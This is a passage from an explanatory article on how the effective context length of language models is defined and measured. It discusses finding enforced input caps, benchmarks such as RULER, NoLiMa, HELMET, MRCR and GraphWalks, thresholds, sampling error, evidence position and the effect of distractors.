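| 5 | 268,750 | Accepted | 268,750 and 275,000 |
| 6 | 271,875 | Accepted | 271,875 and 275,000 |
| 7 | 273,438 | Error | 271,875 and 273,438 |
| 8 | 272,656 | Error | 271,875 and 272,656 |

Eight requests narrow a range of 200,000 tokens to fewer than 1,000. At the model's listed price of $0.75 per million input tokens, the accepted inputs, including the first of 200,000 tokens, would cost about 94 cents in total. The same search is more expensive on GPT-6 Astra, where a single accepted input of 900,000 tokens costs $18.

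The maximum reply length should stay the same throughout, since on some models it affects which inputs the service accepts. The tester also has to read the error messages, because a request can fail for exceeding a rate or file-size limit instead. OpenAI's error code for an overlong input is "context_length_exceeded". Even this error can be misleading if the request contains more than the tester realizes. In *Responses API*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer often received it with short messages and a system prompt of only 7,000 characters. The requests also used stored conversation history and a file-search tool, and the developer suspected that one of these had filled the window. Testing in a new conversation without tools avoids this problem.

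Bisection finds the point at which a service starts to refuse requests, so it doesn't work if the service truncates them instead. To detect truncation, the tester can put a marker, such as a random string of letters, at the start of the input and ask the model to repeat it at the end. *Documentation issues*, another forum thread, quotes OpenAI documentation that describes truncation as removing items from the middle of the conversation, which would leave a marker at the start intact. Using different markers at the start, in the middle and near the end is therefore safer. The tester should also try the text both as one long message and as several short ones, since GPT-5.2 lost text in only one of these forms.

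If the model doesn't report the marker, the service may have removed it, or the model may have received it and failed to find it. The usage record can distinguish the two cases. If the tester sent 100,000 tokens and the record shows 72,019, the service cut the input. If the record shows the full number, the model missed the marker. Where a chat product shows no token counts, the tester can repeat the test, moving the marker a little further from the start each time. If the model finds the marker every time it is past a certain point and never before, truncation is the more likely cause.

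## How effective context length is defined and measured

An enforced cap on input length is exact because a service either accepts a request or rejects it. Output quality usually declines gradually as inputs get longer, so a tester who wants a single number for effective length has to decide how much decline is too much. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) places the effective context window at the point where a model's reasoning "degrades in a way that is no longer desirable". This definition doesn't specify how much degradation that is, so two testers could apply it to the same scores and report different lengths.

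To get a number that others can check, a tester has to choose a task T, a threshold q and a set of input lengths. If s(L) is the model's score on task T with inputs of length L, then

effective length = the largest tested L for which s(L) ≥ q

A harder task or a higher threshold usually shortens the effective length, and the result can only be one of the lengths the tester tried.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

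The best-known task is the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. The tester then repeats this with longer haystacks and with the needle at different depths. Kamradt's needle was a sentence about San Francisco, and his haystack was a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham.

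In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test on 17 models, with 500 examples at each length. Most models found nearly every needle at every length up to their advertised limit. LWM, an open-weight model with an advertised window of a million tokens, scored 100 percent at all six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens. On a broader set of tasks, it averaged 82.3 percent at 4K and 65.0 percent at 128K.

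The needle test is easy partly because the needle stands out. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on claims about whole books, points out that the needle is easier to retrieve because it is unrelated to the text around it. The question also tends to repeat the needle's wording. In the version Hsieh and colleagues used, a typical needle is "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the question asks for the special magic number for long-context. A model can answer by finding the repeated phrase and copying the number after it, without using the rest of the text.

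### RULER's 13 tasks and its threshold

Hsieh and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, built the RULER benchmark to test more than simple retrieval. It has 13 tasks in four groups:

| Group | Number of tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | Find one or more needles, in some tasks among similar decoys |
| Multi-hop tracing | 1 | Follow a chain such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, and list every variable with that value |
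| Aggregation | 2 | Name the most frequent words in a long list |
| Question answering | 2 | Answer a question from a few relevant paragraphs among many irrelevant ones |

Three of the retrieval tasks have a single needle. Another three add decoys, and in two of those the haystack is made up entirely of decoys. In the last two, the model has to retrieve four items at once. In one of the aggregation tasks, the model has to name the ten words that appear 30 times each, while all the others appear three times each.

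Software generates the examples, so a tester can make them any length. Hsieh and colleagues used lengths of 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens, with 500 examples of each task at each length. A model's score at a given length is its average over the 13 tasks.

The RULER threshold is 85.6 percent, the score at 4K tokens of Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model with a 4K window. An effective length of 32K on RULER means that the model scored higher with 32K tokens than Llama-2-7B did with 4K. The threshold is the same for every model, but a different reference model would have produced a different threshold. A model that barely meets it still misses about one-seventh of the available points.

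Sixteen of the 17 models scored below the threshold before reaching their advertised length. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the test stopped at 128K tokens and its advertised window was a million. LWM scored below the threshold even at 4K, despite perfect needle-in-a-haystack scores and training on sequences of up to a million tokens.

### Working through GPT-4's results

GPT-4, with an advertised window of 128K, scored 96.6, 96.3, 95.2, 93.2, 87.0 and 81.2 percent at the six lengths. Its score is above the 85.6 percent threshold at 64K and below it at 128K, so its effective length is 64K, half the advertised figure.

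Hsieh and colleagues also give results for each group of tasks, using Llama-2-7B's score on that group at 4K as the threshold:

| Tasks | Threshold | GPT-4 at 32K | GPT-4 at 64K | GPT-4 at 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 85.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64K |
| Retrieval | 96.9 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 84.8 | 32K |
| Multi-hop tracing | 89.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 128K |
| Aggregation | 84.8 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 64K |
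| Question answering | 49.7 | 68.0 | 61.6 | 59.0 | 128K |

GPT-4 fails retrieval at 64K with a score of 90.9 percent but passes question answering at 128K with 59.0 percent, because the passing thresholds are based on Llama-2-7B, which was very good at retrieval and poor at question answering. Someone who relied on GPT-4's "effective length of 128K" for question answering would get a wrong answer about four times in ten. The overall score also weights retrieval heavily, since eight of the 13 tasks test it.

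The threshold of 85.6 percent, Llama-2-7B's overall score, may be slightly off. A model's group scores, weighted by the number of tasks, should average to its overall score. GPT-4's do, but Llama-2-7B's average 87.2 percent. It isn't clear which figure is wrong, but if the threshold were 87.2 percent, GPT-4's score of 87.0 percent at 64K would fall below it, and its effective length would drop to 32K.

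Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. They chose tasks that most models do well at 4K, did little testing of how prompt wording affects scores, and couldn't check whether the tasks predict performance on realistic work. Low scores can also be hard to interpret. When Yi-34B, an open-weight model, had to name the most common words in a list of 128K tokens, more than 80 percent of its output was text copied from the worked example in the prompt. Without the example, it copied the beginning of the input instead. A low score of this kind shows that the model went wrong on long inputs, but it is weak evidence of how well the model could have counted.

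### NoLiMa and relative thresholds

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) changed both the needle and the threshold. Its questions share few words with the evidence, so a model can't find the answer by matching phrases. For example, the needle may state that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the two by knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. The benchmark has 58 pairs of questions and needles. Placing each needle at many depths in several haystacks gives 7,540 tests at each context length.

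The threshold for effective context length is 85 percent of the model's base score, which is its score on the same questions when the input is short. GPT-4o had a base score of 99.3 percent, so its threshold was 84.4 percent. At 32K tokens it scored 69.7 percent, below the threshold, although its advertised window was 128K tokens.

Using a relative threshold changes the result for some of the other models. GPT-4.1 has an effective length of 16K by NoLiMa's rule, but applying RULER's 85.6 percent threshold to the same scores reduces it to 8K. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an effective length of 4K by NoLiMa's rule but would already fail RULER's threshold at 1K, evidently because it had difficulty with some of the questions even in short contexts.

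NoLiMa's base score is the best result from three short lengths, which is partly luck, so the base is a little too high and the threshold a little too strict. The main results end at 32K, so they can't distinguish a model that would fail at 64K from one that would still work at a million tokens. NoLiMa also gives Llama 3.1 70B's effective length on RULER as 32K, while RULER's own results give 64K. An effective length copied without its scores is hard to check, which is a good reason for an answer key to record both.

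Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, give the main argument for relative measures. An absolute score mixes a model's general ability at a task with its ability to cope with length, so a strong model can look good at long inputs merely because it started high. Their measure, LongScore, removes the starting level:

LongScore at length L = (score at L − base score) / base score

The base score here is the average of the scores at 2K, 4K and 6K, which avoids the problem of picking the best score. A model passes an 85 percent relative threshold when its LongScore is at least −0.15.

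When Yang and colleagues applied the formula to RULER's results, Yi-34B moved ahead of Llama 3.1 70B. Llama had the higher average at 8K and beyond, 88.2 percent to Yi's 86.3, but Yi's average was 7.5 percent below its 4K score, while Llama's was 8.6 percent below.

A relative threshold can mislead in the other direction, by passing a model that gets most answers wrong. A model that scores 40 percent on short inputs and 36 percent at 128K passes because it has kept 90 percent of its short-input score. A relative threshold is the better way to measure how length affects a model, but an absolute threshold is more useful when deciding whether to trust the model with a long document.

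### How the rule changes the answer

Suppose a model has these scores, and the tester uses the 8K result, 95 percent, as the short-input score. The relative threshold is then 0.85 × 95, or 80.75 percent.

| Input length | Score | Absolute threshold (85.6) | Relative threshold (80.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 95 | Pass | Pass |
| 16K | 93 | Pass | Pass |
| 32K | 90 | Pass | Pass |
| 64K | 84 | Fail | Pass |
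| 128K | 78 | Fail | Fail |

The effective length is 32K by the absolute rule and 64K by the relative one. Nothing about the model or the measurements has changed.

RULER's published scores show that the difference can be larger. The next table applies both rules to them, with each model's 4K score as the base:

| Model | Score at 4K | Relative threshold | Effective length, absolute | Effective length, relative |
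|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 82.1 | 64K | 64K |
| GLM4 (9B) | 94.7 | 80.5 | 64K | 128K or more |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 95.5 | 81.2 | 32K | 64K |
| Gradient's Llama 3 (70B) | 95.1 | 80.8 | 16K | 64K |
| LWM (7B) | 82.3 | 70.0 | Under 4K | 16K |

GPT-4's effective length is the same under both rules, while that of Gradient's version of Llama 3 is four times as long under the relative rule. The relative rule is more lenient for all of these models, since 85 percent of any score up to 100 is at most 85. It could be stricter only if the absolute threshold were lower, as it is for RULER's question-answering tasks.

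### Paulsen's maximum effective context window

Paulsen (2025), in *Context Is What You Need*, reported much shorter lengths than either benchmark. The study gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists of simple facts such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons." It then asked one of four questions:

- how many objects a given person has
- how many objects of a given color or type there are
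- how many objects there are in total
- which people have objects of a given color or type, with their numbers strung together in alphabetical order of the owners' names

Paulsen repeatedly lengthened and shuffled the lists, recording whether the answer was correct each time. According to the study, a few leading models failed with as few as 100 tokens, and most had deteriorated severely by 1,000. All fell short of their advertised windows, some by more than 99 percent. The models' ranking also depended on the question. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the best at adding up selected objects but among the worst at looking up one person.

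These results are hard to interpret as limits on context, because in three of the four questions the work grows with the input. Each fact takes roughly ten tokens, so a list of 1,000 tokens contains about a hundred numbers, and adding that many without a mistake is difficult for a model however large its window is. Models had fewer numbers to add when a question covered only the objects of one color or type, which may explain why they did better on those questions than when they had to add everything. Paulsen took the difference as further evidence that large contexts are ineffective.

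Looking up one person avoids this problem because the answer is a single number however long the list is. Models did best on this question, which was tested up to about 90,000 tokens, while the other three were tested up to about 3,600. The figure of 1,000 tokens therefore reflects the harder questions and shouldn't be used as a general measure of the models' ability to use context.

Paulsen defines the maximum effective context window as the largest number of tokens, for a given type of problem, before performance "begins to degrade in a measurable fashion". Whether a decline is measurable depends on the amount of data. With 100 answers at each length, a drop in accuracy from 99 to 97 percent could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it would clearly be real. A larger study could therefore find a shorter effective window for the same model.

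The study doesn't give a table of effective windows either. It reports extremely small p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if length had no effect on accuracy, so length (or something that grows with it) clearly matters. But p-values don't show the length at which a model stops being good enough. To find GPT-5's effective window as Paulsen defines it, a tester would have to choose a threshold and read the length off a graph.

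### Gaps between the tested lengths

RULER doubles the length at each step, so it can understate a model's effective length by almost a factor of two. Gradient's version of Llama 3, which has an advertised window of a million tokens, scored 90.8 percent at 16K and 85.4 percent at 32K. The second score missed the 85.6 percent threshold by 0.2 points, so Hsieh and colleagues list the model's effective length as 16K. If the score fell in a straight line between the two lengths, it crossed the threshold at about 31K.

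A tester can avoid false precision by reporting both a passing and a failing length, such as "passed at 16K, failed at 32K". Testing lengths in between narrows the gap. Bisection works well for finding an enforced cap but is less reliable here, because one unlucky score near the threshold sends the search into the wrong half.

Some models pass at every length tested. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4 percent at 128K, the longest length in RULER, so RULER lists its effective length as "over 128K". This is a lower bound, and the scores don't show whether the model would have failed at 150K or passed at a million. Recording the result as "128K" would wrongly imply that the model's limit is known.

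Scores don't always fall steadily as inputs get longer. LongLoRA, a model with an advertised window of 100K, scored 56.0 percent on variable tracing at 32K and 69.2 percent at 64K. The passing threshold was 58.8 percent. Hsieh and colleagues report LongLoRA's effective length as 64K, the longest length at which it passed, even though it failed at 32K. Under a stricter definition, which also requires the model to pass at every shorter tested length, its effective length is 16K.

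An average over positions can hide failures too, since a model may find evidence in one part of the input and miss it in another. *Needle Threading* (2024) measures retrieval at many lengths and positions and draws a boundary beyond which retrieval becomes unreliable. For the single-needle task, the effective length is the shortest length on that boundary, which is the limit at the worst position.

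The unit of length can also cause errors. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to inputs of 10,000 to one million characters. It counts characters because tokenizers differ, so readers have to convert its results to tokens before comparing them with an advertised window. A million characters of English is about 250,000 tokens.

### Sampling error

A score from a limited number of questions is an estimate. If a model's true success rate is p and the tester asks n independent questions, the standard error of the measured score is

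√(p(1 − p) / n)

The measured score falls within one standard error of the true score about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95 percent of the time. For a score near 85 percent, the standard error is about 3.6 points with 100 questions and 1.6 points with 500. With 50 questions, which Yen and colleagues used for each dataset at 512,000 tokens, it would be about 5 points.

These errors are large enough to change an effective length. Suppose a model's true score at 64K is 87 percent and the threshold is 85 percent. The model would fail by chance more than one time in five with 100 questions, and about one time in twelve with 500. If the next shorter length tested is 32K, such a failure halves the reported effective length.

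RULER's overall scores come from 6,500 examples at each length, so their standard error is at most about 0.4 points. Gradient's model missed the threshold at 32K by 0.2 points, which is less than that upper limit, so a repeat of the test with new examples might have given an effective length of 32K instead of 16K. The threshold, Llama-2-7B's score of 85.6 percent, also has measurement error.

Researchers who borrow a benchmark often run a smaller version of it. *HeadMem* (2026), which proposes a way to compress what a model has read, runs NoLiMa on Llama 3.1 8B with 290 samples at each length instead of 7,540. For scores near 85 percent, this raises the standard error from 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points. The paper also tests only 8K, 32K and 128K, so an effective length taken from its scores could be too low by almost a factor of four. These limitations matter less for the paper's purpose,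 which is to compare methods on the same samples, than they would if its scores were used as reference values for effective length.

The formula can also make a large test look more precise than it is, because it assumes the questions are independent. NoLiMa's 7,540 tests reuse 58 question-needle pairs, 130 times each. Repeating a pair at new depths and in new haystacks gives a precise score for that pair, but a different set of 58 pairs could be noticeably easier or harder.

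A tester can allow for sampling error by leaving a margin around the threshold. With 500 questions and a threshold of 85 percent, two standard errors are about 3.2 percentage points, so a score above 88.2 percent is a clear pass and one below 81.8 percent is a clear failure. For a score in between, the tester can either ask more questions at that length or record the result as inconclusive.

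## How effective length changes with the task, the position of the evidence and the distractors

By late 2026, the best models could retrieve text reliably over almost all of their advertised window. Following a chain of links through the text was harder at the same length. One model can therefore have an effective length of about a million tokens on one task and much less on another, even with the same threshold.

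### Retrieval among near-duplicates

OpenAI measures retrieval with a test called MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model reads a long synthetic conversation containing several similar pieces of writing and has to reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs. The eight-needle version has eight similar pieces, and the model has to track their order as well as find them, because choosing among them at random would be right only an eighth of the time.

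OpenAI reports scores for GPT-6 Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The score for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, comes from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026).

| Model | 256K to 512K tokens | 512K to 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

Within one year, the share of points that OpenAI's models lost on the longest inputs fell from almost two-thirds to less than a twentieth. With a threshold of 85 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol passes on inputs between 256K and 512K tokens but fails on longer ones, while GPT-6 Astra passes on both.

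For these figures, OpenAI gives each model's highest score at any reasoning effort, so a customer who uses a cheaper setting may get worse results. The longest range also extends past the 922,000 input tokens that OpenAI's service accepts for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's comparison has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models. In March, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent at 1M tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 percent. These scores are only roughly comparable with OpenAI's, which cover a range of lengths. Still, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all had advertised windows of about a million tokens, and their scores near that length ranged from 24.5 to 76 percent.

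### Following links through a graph

GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, fills the context window with a graph, written as a long list of one-way links between nodes. The nodes have meaningless names made of letters and digits. In the "parents" task, the model must name every node that links directly to a given node. In the breadth-first task, it must name every node a certain number of steps away from a starting node.

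Suppose the list contains the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and D→F. D's only parent is B. Starting from A, B and C are one step away, D and E are two steps away, and F is three steps away.

The score, F1, combines two shares: how many of the model's answers are right, and how many of the right answers it gave. If there are ten right answers and the model names eight of them plus two wrong ones, both shares are 80 percent, and so is F1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives these F1 scores:

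| Task and length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256K | 99.96 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1M | 97.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first, 256K | 91.1 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first, 1M | 79.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

With a threshold of 85, Mythos 5 passes the parents task at 1M tokens but fails the breadth-first task at that length. Both tasks use the same kind of text, so the difference must come from what the model has to do with it. A likely reason is that the parents task gives the model the name to look for. In the breadth-first task, the names to look for at the second step depend on what the model finds in the first. If it misses a node early on, it can also miss everything reached through that node.

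The Claude scores are easier to compare with one another than with GPT-5.5's, which Anthropic took from OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic changed the scoring to give full marks for an empty answer when no node qualifies. It also reworded the breadth-first question to ask for nodes at exactly the given depth, because the original could mean all nodes up to that depth.

Outsiders can't repeat the 1M tests through Anthropic's public service because the problems are slightly longer than its million-token limit.

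*LEAPS*, the independent study with the cup game, found a similar gap between recalling facts and tracking changes. It tested neither GPT-6 Astra nor Mythos 5, so the newest models may do better.

The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, no longer includes GraphWalks and reports only ProgramBench. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3 percent for Fable 5.

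Anthropic prefers ProgramBench because it resembles practical work and its runs cover many context lengths, up to the full million tokens. However, the result is a single average over those lengths, so it doesn't show the length at which quality starts to fall. A low score could also mean that the programming was too hard, regardless of length.

Anthropic upgraded both models again in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The GraphWalks scores for Mythos 5 are therefore two versions old and shouldn't be used to estimate the current model's scores.

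### Why a synthetic score may not predict practical work

MRCR and GraphWalks use artificial text, which makes it easy to control the length and check the answers. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined whether scores on such tests predict how well models do more practical work. It tested 51 models on synthetic recall and six kinds of practical task, at five lengths from 8K to 128K tokens.

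The results for GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B show the problem:

| Task | GPT-4o, 8K | GPT-4o, 128K | Llama 3.1 8B, 8K | Llama 3.1 8B, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one needle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harder synthetic recall | 99.8 | 97.0 | 99.4 | 91.1 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | 73.4 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Answering with citations | 45.8 | 45.3 | 35.4 | 3.4 |
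| Ranking passages by relevance | 75.6 | 47.9 | 58.7 | 15.0 |
| Learning to classify from examples | 83.2 | 84.6 | 69.8 | 83.4 |
| Questions about long documents | 40.4 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 45.6 |
| Summarizing | 29.0 | 43.6 | 23.2 | 31.5 |

GPT-4o and Llama both found every needle at every length, so the needle test alone could not distinguish them. But when they had to answer questions and cite the supporting passages, GPT-4o's score changed little between 8K and 128K tokens, while Llama's fell by nine-tenths.

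If a model's effective length is the longest context at which it keeps at least 85 percent of its 8K score, that length varies by task. Llama's effective length is at least 128K for synthetic recall but only 8K for citations and ranking, because it falls below the threshold on both at 16K. GPT-4o's is 32K for ranking and at least 128K for citations. When Llama answers questions from retrieved passages at 128K, it exceeds the threshold by only 0.3 points, which is too little to count as a clear pass.

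The rule doesn't work for long-document and summarization tasks, because scores rise as longer inputs include more of the document. The researchers cut off the end of each document to fit the input length, so at 8K tokens a model saw only the beginning of a novel and often lacked the part it needed. Effective length makes sense only if the shortest input contains everything the task requires.

Yen and colleagues also compared how the tests ranked 30 models at 128K tokens, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The needle test's correlation with each kind of practical task was at most 0.8, and the average RULER score's was below 0.85.

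A correlation near 0.8 is still substantial, though part of it is probably because better models tend to be better at everything. The needle test didn't help much in choosing among good models because most models scored close to either 100 percent or zero. Versions with similar needles as decoys separated the models better. The best predictor was answering questions from retrieved passages, where the irrelevant passages covered related topics but didn't contain the answer.

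These models are now old, and we can infer little about current ones from their scores. But GPT-6 Astra's score of 100 percent on MRCR between 256K and 512K tokens creates the same difficulty. Once several models score close to 100 percent, we can no longer use the test to tell which of them would be better at citing or ranking passages of the same total length.

### Evidence in the middle of the input

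Accuracy can also depend on where the evidence appears in the input. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known study of this, moved the passage containing the answer to different positions among passages that did not contain it. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve and was higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the input than when it was in between.

An average score can hide poor performance in the middle of a document. Suppose a model finds 98 percent of the evidence in the first and last thirds of a document, but only 70 percent in the middle third. Its average is about 89 percent, so it passes a threshold of 85 percent. But if a lawyer uses the model to find a key clause in the middle third of a contract, it has a 30 percent chance of missing the clause.

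The U shape also shows that distance can't be the whole explanation. When the question comes at the end of the input, evidence at the beginning is farthest away, yet models found it more easily than evidence in the middle. The shortage of long distances in training may make distant evidence harder to use in general, but it would not by itself make performance rise again toward the beginning.

In a newer study, *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) found no such weakness on a simpler task. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of invented measurements of how strongly numbered drug compounds act on numbered targets, then asked for the value for a particular compound and target. Each measurement took about 27 tokens, and each question had exactly one correct answer.

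The model answered every question correctly with 7,000 facts, which took up 97.5 percent of its 200,000-token window, although the researchers had expected accuracy to decline as the list grew. Accuracy was 99 percent with 3,000 and with 5,000 facts. At each of those sizes, the researchers asked 30 questions about each of five versions of the list, so 99 percent corresponds to about one mistake in 150 answers.

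Zahn and Chana conclude that there was no "lost in the middle" effect. They report overall accuracy rather than accuracy by position, but all 150 questions were answered correctly. If the questions were spread evenly over the 7,000 facts, about 50 concerned the middle third. With all 50 answered correctly, the true error rate there is unlikely to be above about 6 percent.

When the list grew further, accuracy was still 100 percent with 7,200 facts, but at 7,400 every request failed because the prompt exceeded the enforced cap. For this model and this task, the effective length was practically the same as the cap.

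Zahn and Chana suggest that structured facts are easier to find than relevant passages in ordinary prose, because the drug and the target together identify the exact line. That is plausible, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much newer than the models in the 2023 study, which could also explain the difference. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same model on both tasks.

The result doesn't carry over to harder questions or to other models. On questions that required combining several facts, accuracy with the facts in the prompt was only 31.6 percent. GPT-4o was tested on five versions of the same kind of list, each with 1,000 facts. It got 93 percent of the answers right on one version and none on the other four. A gradual loss of recall is unlikely to produce such a split, and the researchers suspect a hard limit or systematic refusals.

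### Does length itself cause the decline?

A tester could measure effective length with any filler text and expect a similar result with other text if length itself caused the errors. But if the errors come mainly from misleading content, a model may handle 500,000 tokens of one text and fail on 20,000 of another.

*Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 leading models and gave the decline its popular name. (Zahn and Chana instead use the term for the information that models lose when software repeatedly summarizes a conversation.) Liu (2026) points out in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that studies of this kind usually change length and content together. Adding a thousand tokens makes the input longer, but the added text may also resemble the answer.

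Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, tried to isolate length by keeping a passage of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer and putting more and more irrelevant text in front of it. They used two sets of questions, SQuAD, where the answer is in a single passage, and HotpotQA, where the model has to combine evidence from several documents. GPT-4.1 gave this share of exactly correct answers:

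| Total length in tokens | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| 512 | 59.0% | 40.5% |
| 1,024 | 59.5% | 33.0% |
| 2,048 | 57.0% | 30.5% |

GPT-4.1's score fell by 6.5 points on SQuAD and 27 points on HotpotQA. With a threshold of 85 percent of the starting score, its effective length would be at least 2,048 tokens on SQuAD but only 256 on HotpotQA, although its advertised window is a million tokens.

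The 256-token figure reflects the test more than the model. The researchers kept a passage containing the answer, but a HotpotQA question also needs evidence from elsewhere, which a 256-token extract may not include. The added text came from other questions in the same collection, so some of it could look relevant. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of length from that of competing content, and it may not separate either from the effect of missing evidence.

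When the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, SQuAD accuracy fell by about a tenth and HotpotQA accuracy by about half. These losses are far smaller than Dhara and Sheth's simple model predicts. It assumes that evidence receives attention in proportion to its share of the tokens, which would fall to an eighth over this range. For a question with two steps, the reduction would apply twice, cutting the chance of success to one sixty-fourth. Language models evidently don't divide their attention equally among all tokens.

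### Hiding the extra text

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tried to test the effect of length without irrelevant content. By Liu's account, the researchers hid all the irrelevant tokens from the model's attention but left the position numbers unchanged, which left a large gap in the numbering of the relevant text. Performance still fell by at least 7.9 percent at 30,000 tokens, and the researchers concluded that length alone harms performance.

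Liu repeated the experiment with two open-weight models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Inserting 30,000 tokens between the question and the answer options lowered the models' scores by 11 to 18 percentage points. The effect therefore seems real.

To find out whether length was the cause, Liu then compared hidden text with visible text in a retrieval task. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about the river's code. The surrounding text was of one of three kinds:

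- neutral text, which was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence
- the same neutral text, hidden from attention but still counted in the positions
- competing statements in the same form, such as a secret code for some other noun

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, accuracy at 32K tokens was 96 to 99 percent when the neutral text was visible and 48 to 54 percent when it was hidden. Liu attributes the difference to the gap in the positions, which the model never encountered in training. Neither distance nor length can explain it, because the evidence was equally far from the question in both cases.

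This is a good reason not to treat hidden text as a neutral measure of length, at least in retrieval, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length on reasoning. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 percent with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral filler and 36.0 percent with the same amount of blank space. Liu didn't test visible filler on MMLU beyond that length, so the losses at 30,000 tokens could come from the gap, the length or both.

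### How competing text draws attention away

Competing statements hurt performance far more than neutral text did. With them, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 11 to 21 percent at lengths from 8K to 32K tokens. At 32K, they reduced the model's probability for the correct code by a median factor of about 117, while neutral numbers hardly changed it.

Liu explains this through the way a model distributes attention. It converts the tokens' scores into shares that add up to one. If the evidence has the score s* and the other tokens have the scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the share of the evidence is

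a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose the evidence is one token and each token of neutral text scores 12 points lower. Under the formula, each neutral token gets about 0.000006 times as much attention as the evidence, so even 32,000 of them leave the evidence with 84 percent of the attention. Adding a single distractor token with the same score as the evidence would reduce that share to 46 percent.

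Measurements inside the models fit this account. Across 126,473 trials with five models, the share of attention on the evidence accounted for 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, while length accounted for 2 to 8 percent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct answer lost almost no probability until the share fell to about 35 percent, and then the loss rose steeply. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so the association is strong but doesn't prove that reduced attention caused the loss.

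The retrieval results have a weakness that matters more for effective length. Liu chose the nouns in the competing statements at random from a list of 51, so some statements gave a different code for the river. The question doesn't say which code to report, so if a text gives two codes for the river, even a perfect reader can only guess. At 32K tokens, the average input contained about 50 competing codes.

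Much of the apparent failure comes from questions without a clear answer. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent when no statement contradicted the evidence and 25 to 52 percent when at least one did. Statements about other nouns, which leave the question answerable, did little harm. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so we can't tell from this experiment how much harm statements about other nouns do on their own at those lengths.

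Contradictions are common in real documents, and Liu sensibly advises resolving them before giving text to a model. But a test of how well a model uses long inputs needs questions with a correct answer. MRCR has such questions because the request specifies which of the eight similar pieces the model should reproduce.

Other experiments show that similar text can be harmless or very harmful when the answer is clear. Zahn and Chana gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 1,000 facts that differed only in details such as the name of a mutation, and it never confused them. But in Jain and Velingker's test, a few almost-sorted runs of words made Claude Opus 4.6 miss the sorted one nearly every time, though a limit on output may have contributed. Similarity seems to do most harm when the model can't quickly tell the right item from the wrong ones. An exact name is enough to pick out a drug measurement,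 but a model has to check each candidate run word by word.

The evidence that length alone does little harm comes from models and inputs that are small by current standards. Liu's retrieval tests used models of at most 3 billion parameters and inputs of at most 32K tokens. Under the attention formula, a million neutral tokens in the example above would leave the evidence with only 14 percent of the attention, even with no distractors. A model can avoid this by giving irrelevant tokens lower scores, and GPT-6 Astra's MRCR results suggest that large models can limit the loss somehow. But neutral text that does no harm at 32K tokens may still do harm at a million.

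For retrieval, then, competing content is more likely to be the main cause at the lengths Liu tested. For reasoning over long inputs, the main cause is still disputed. An experiment could settle this by giving a large model the same reasoning problems at 32K, 256K and 1M tokens, with visible neutral text in one condition and answerable distractors in another.

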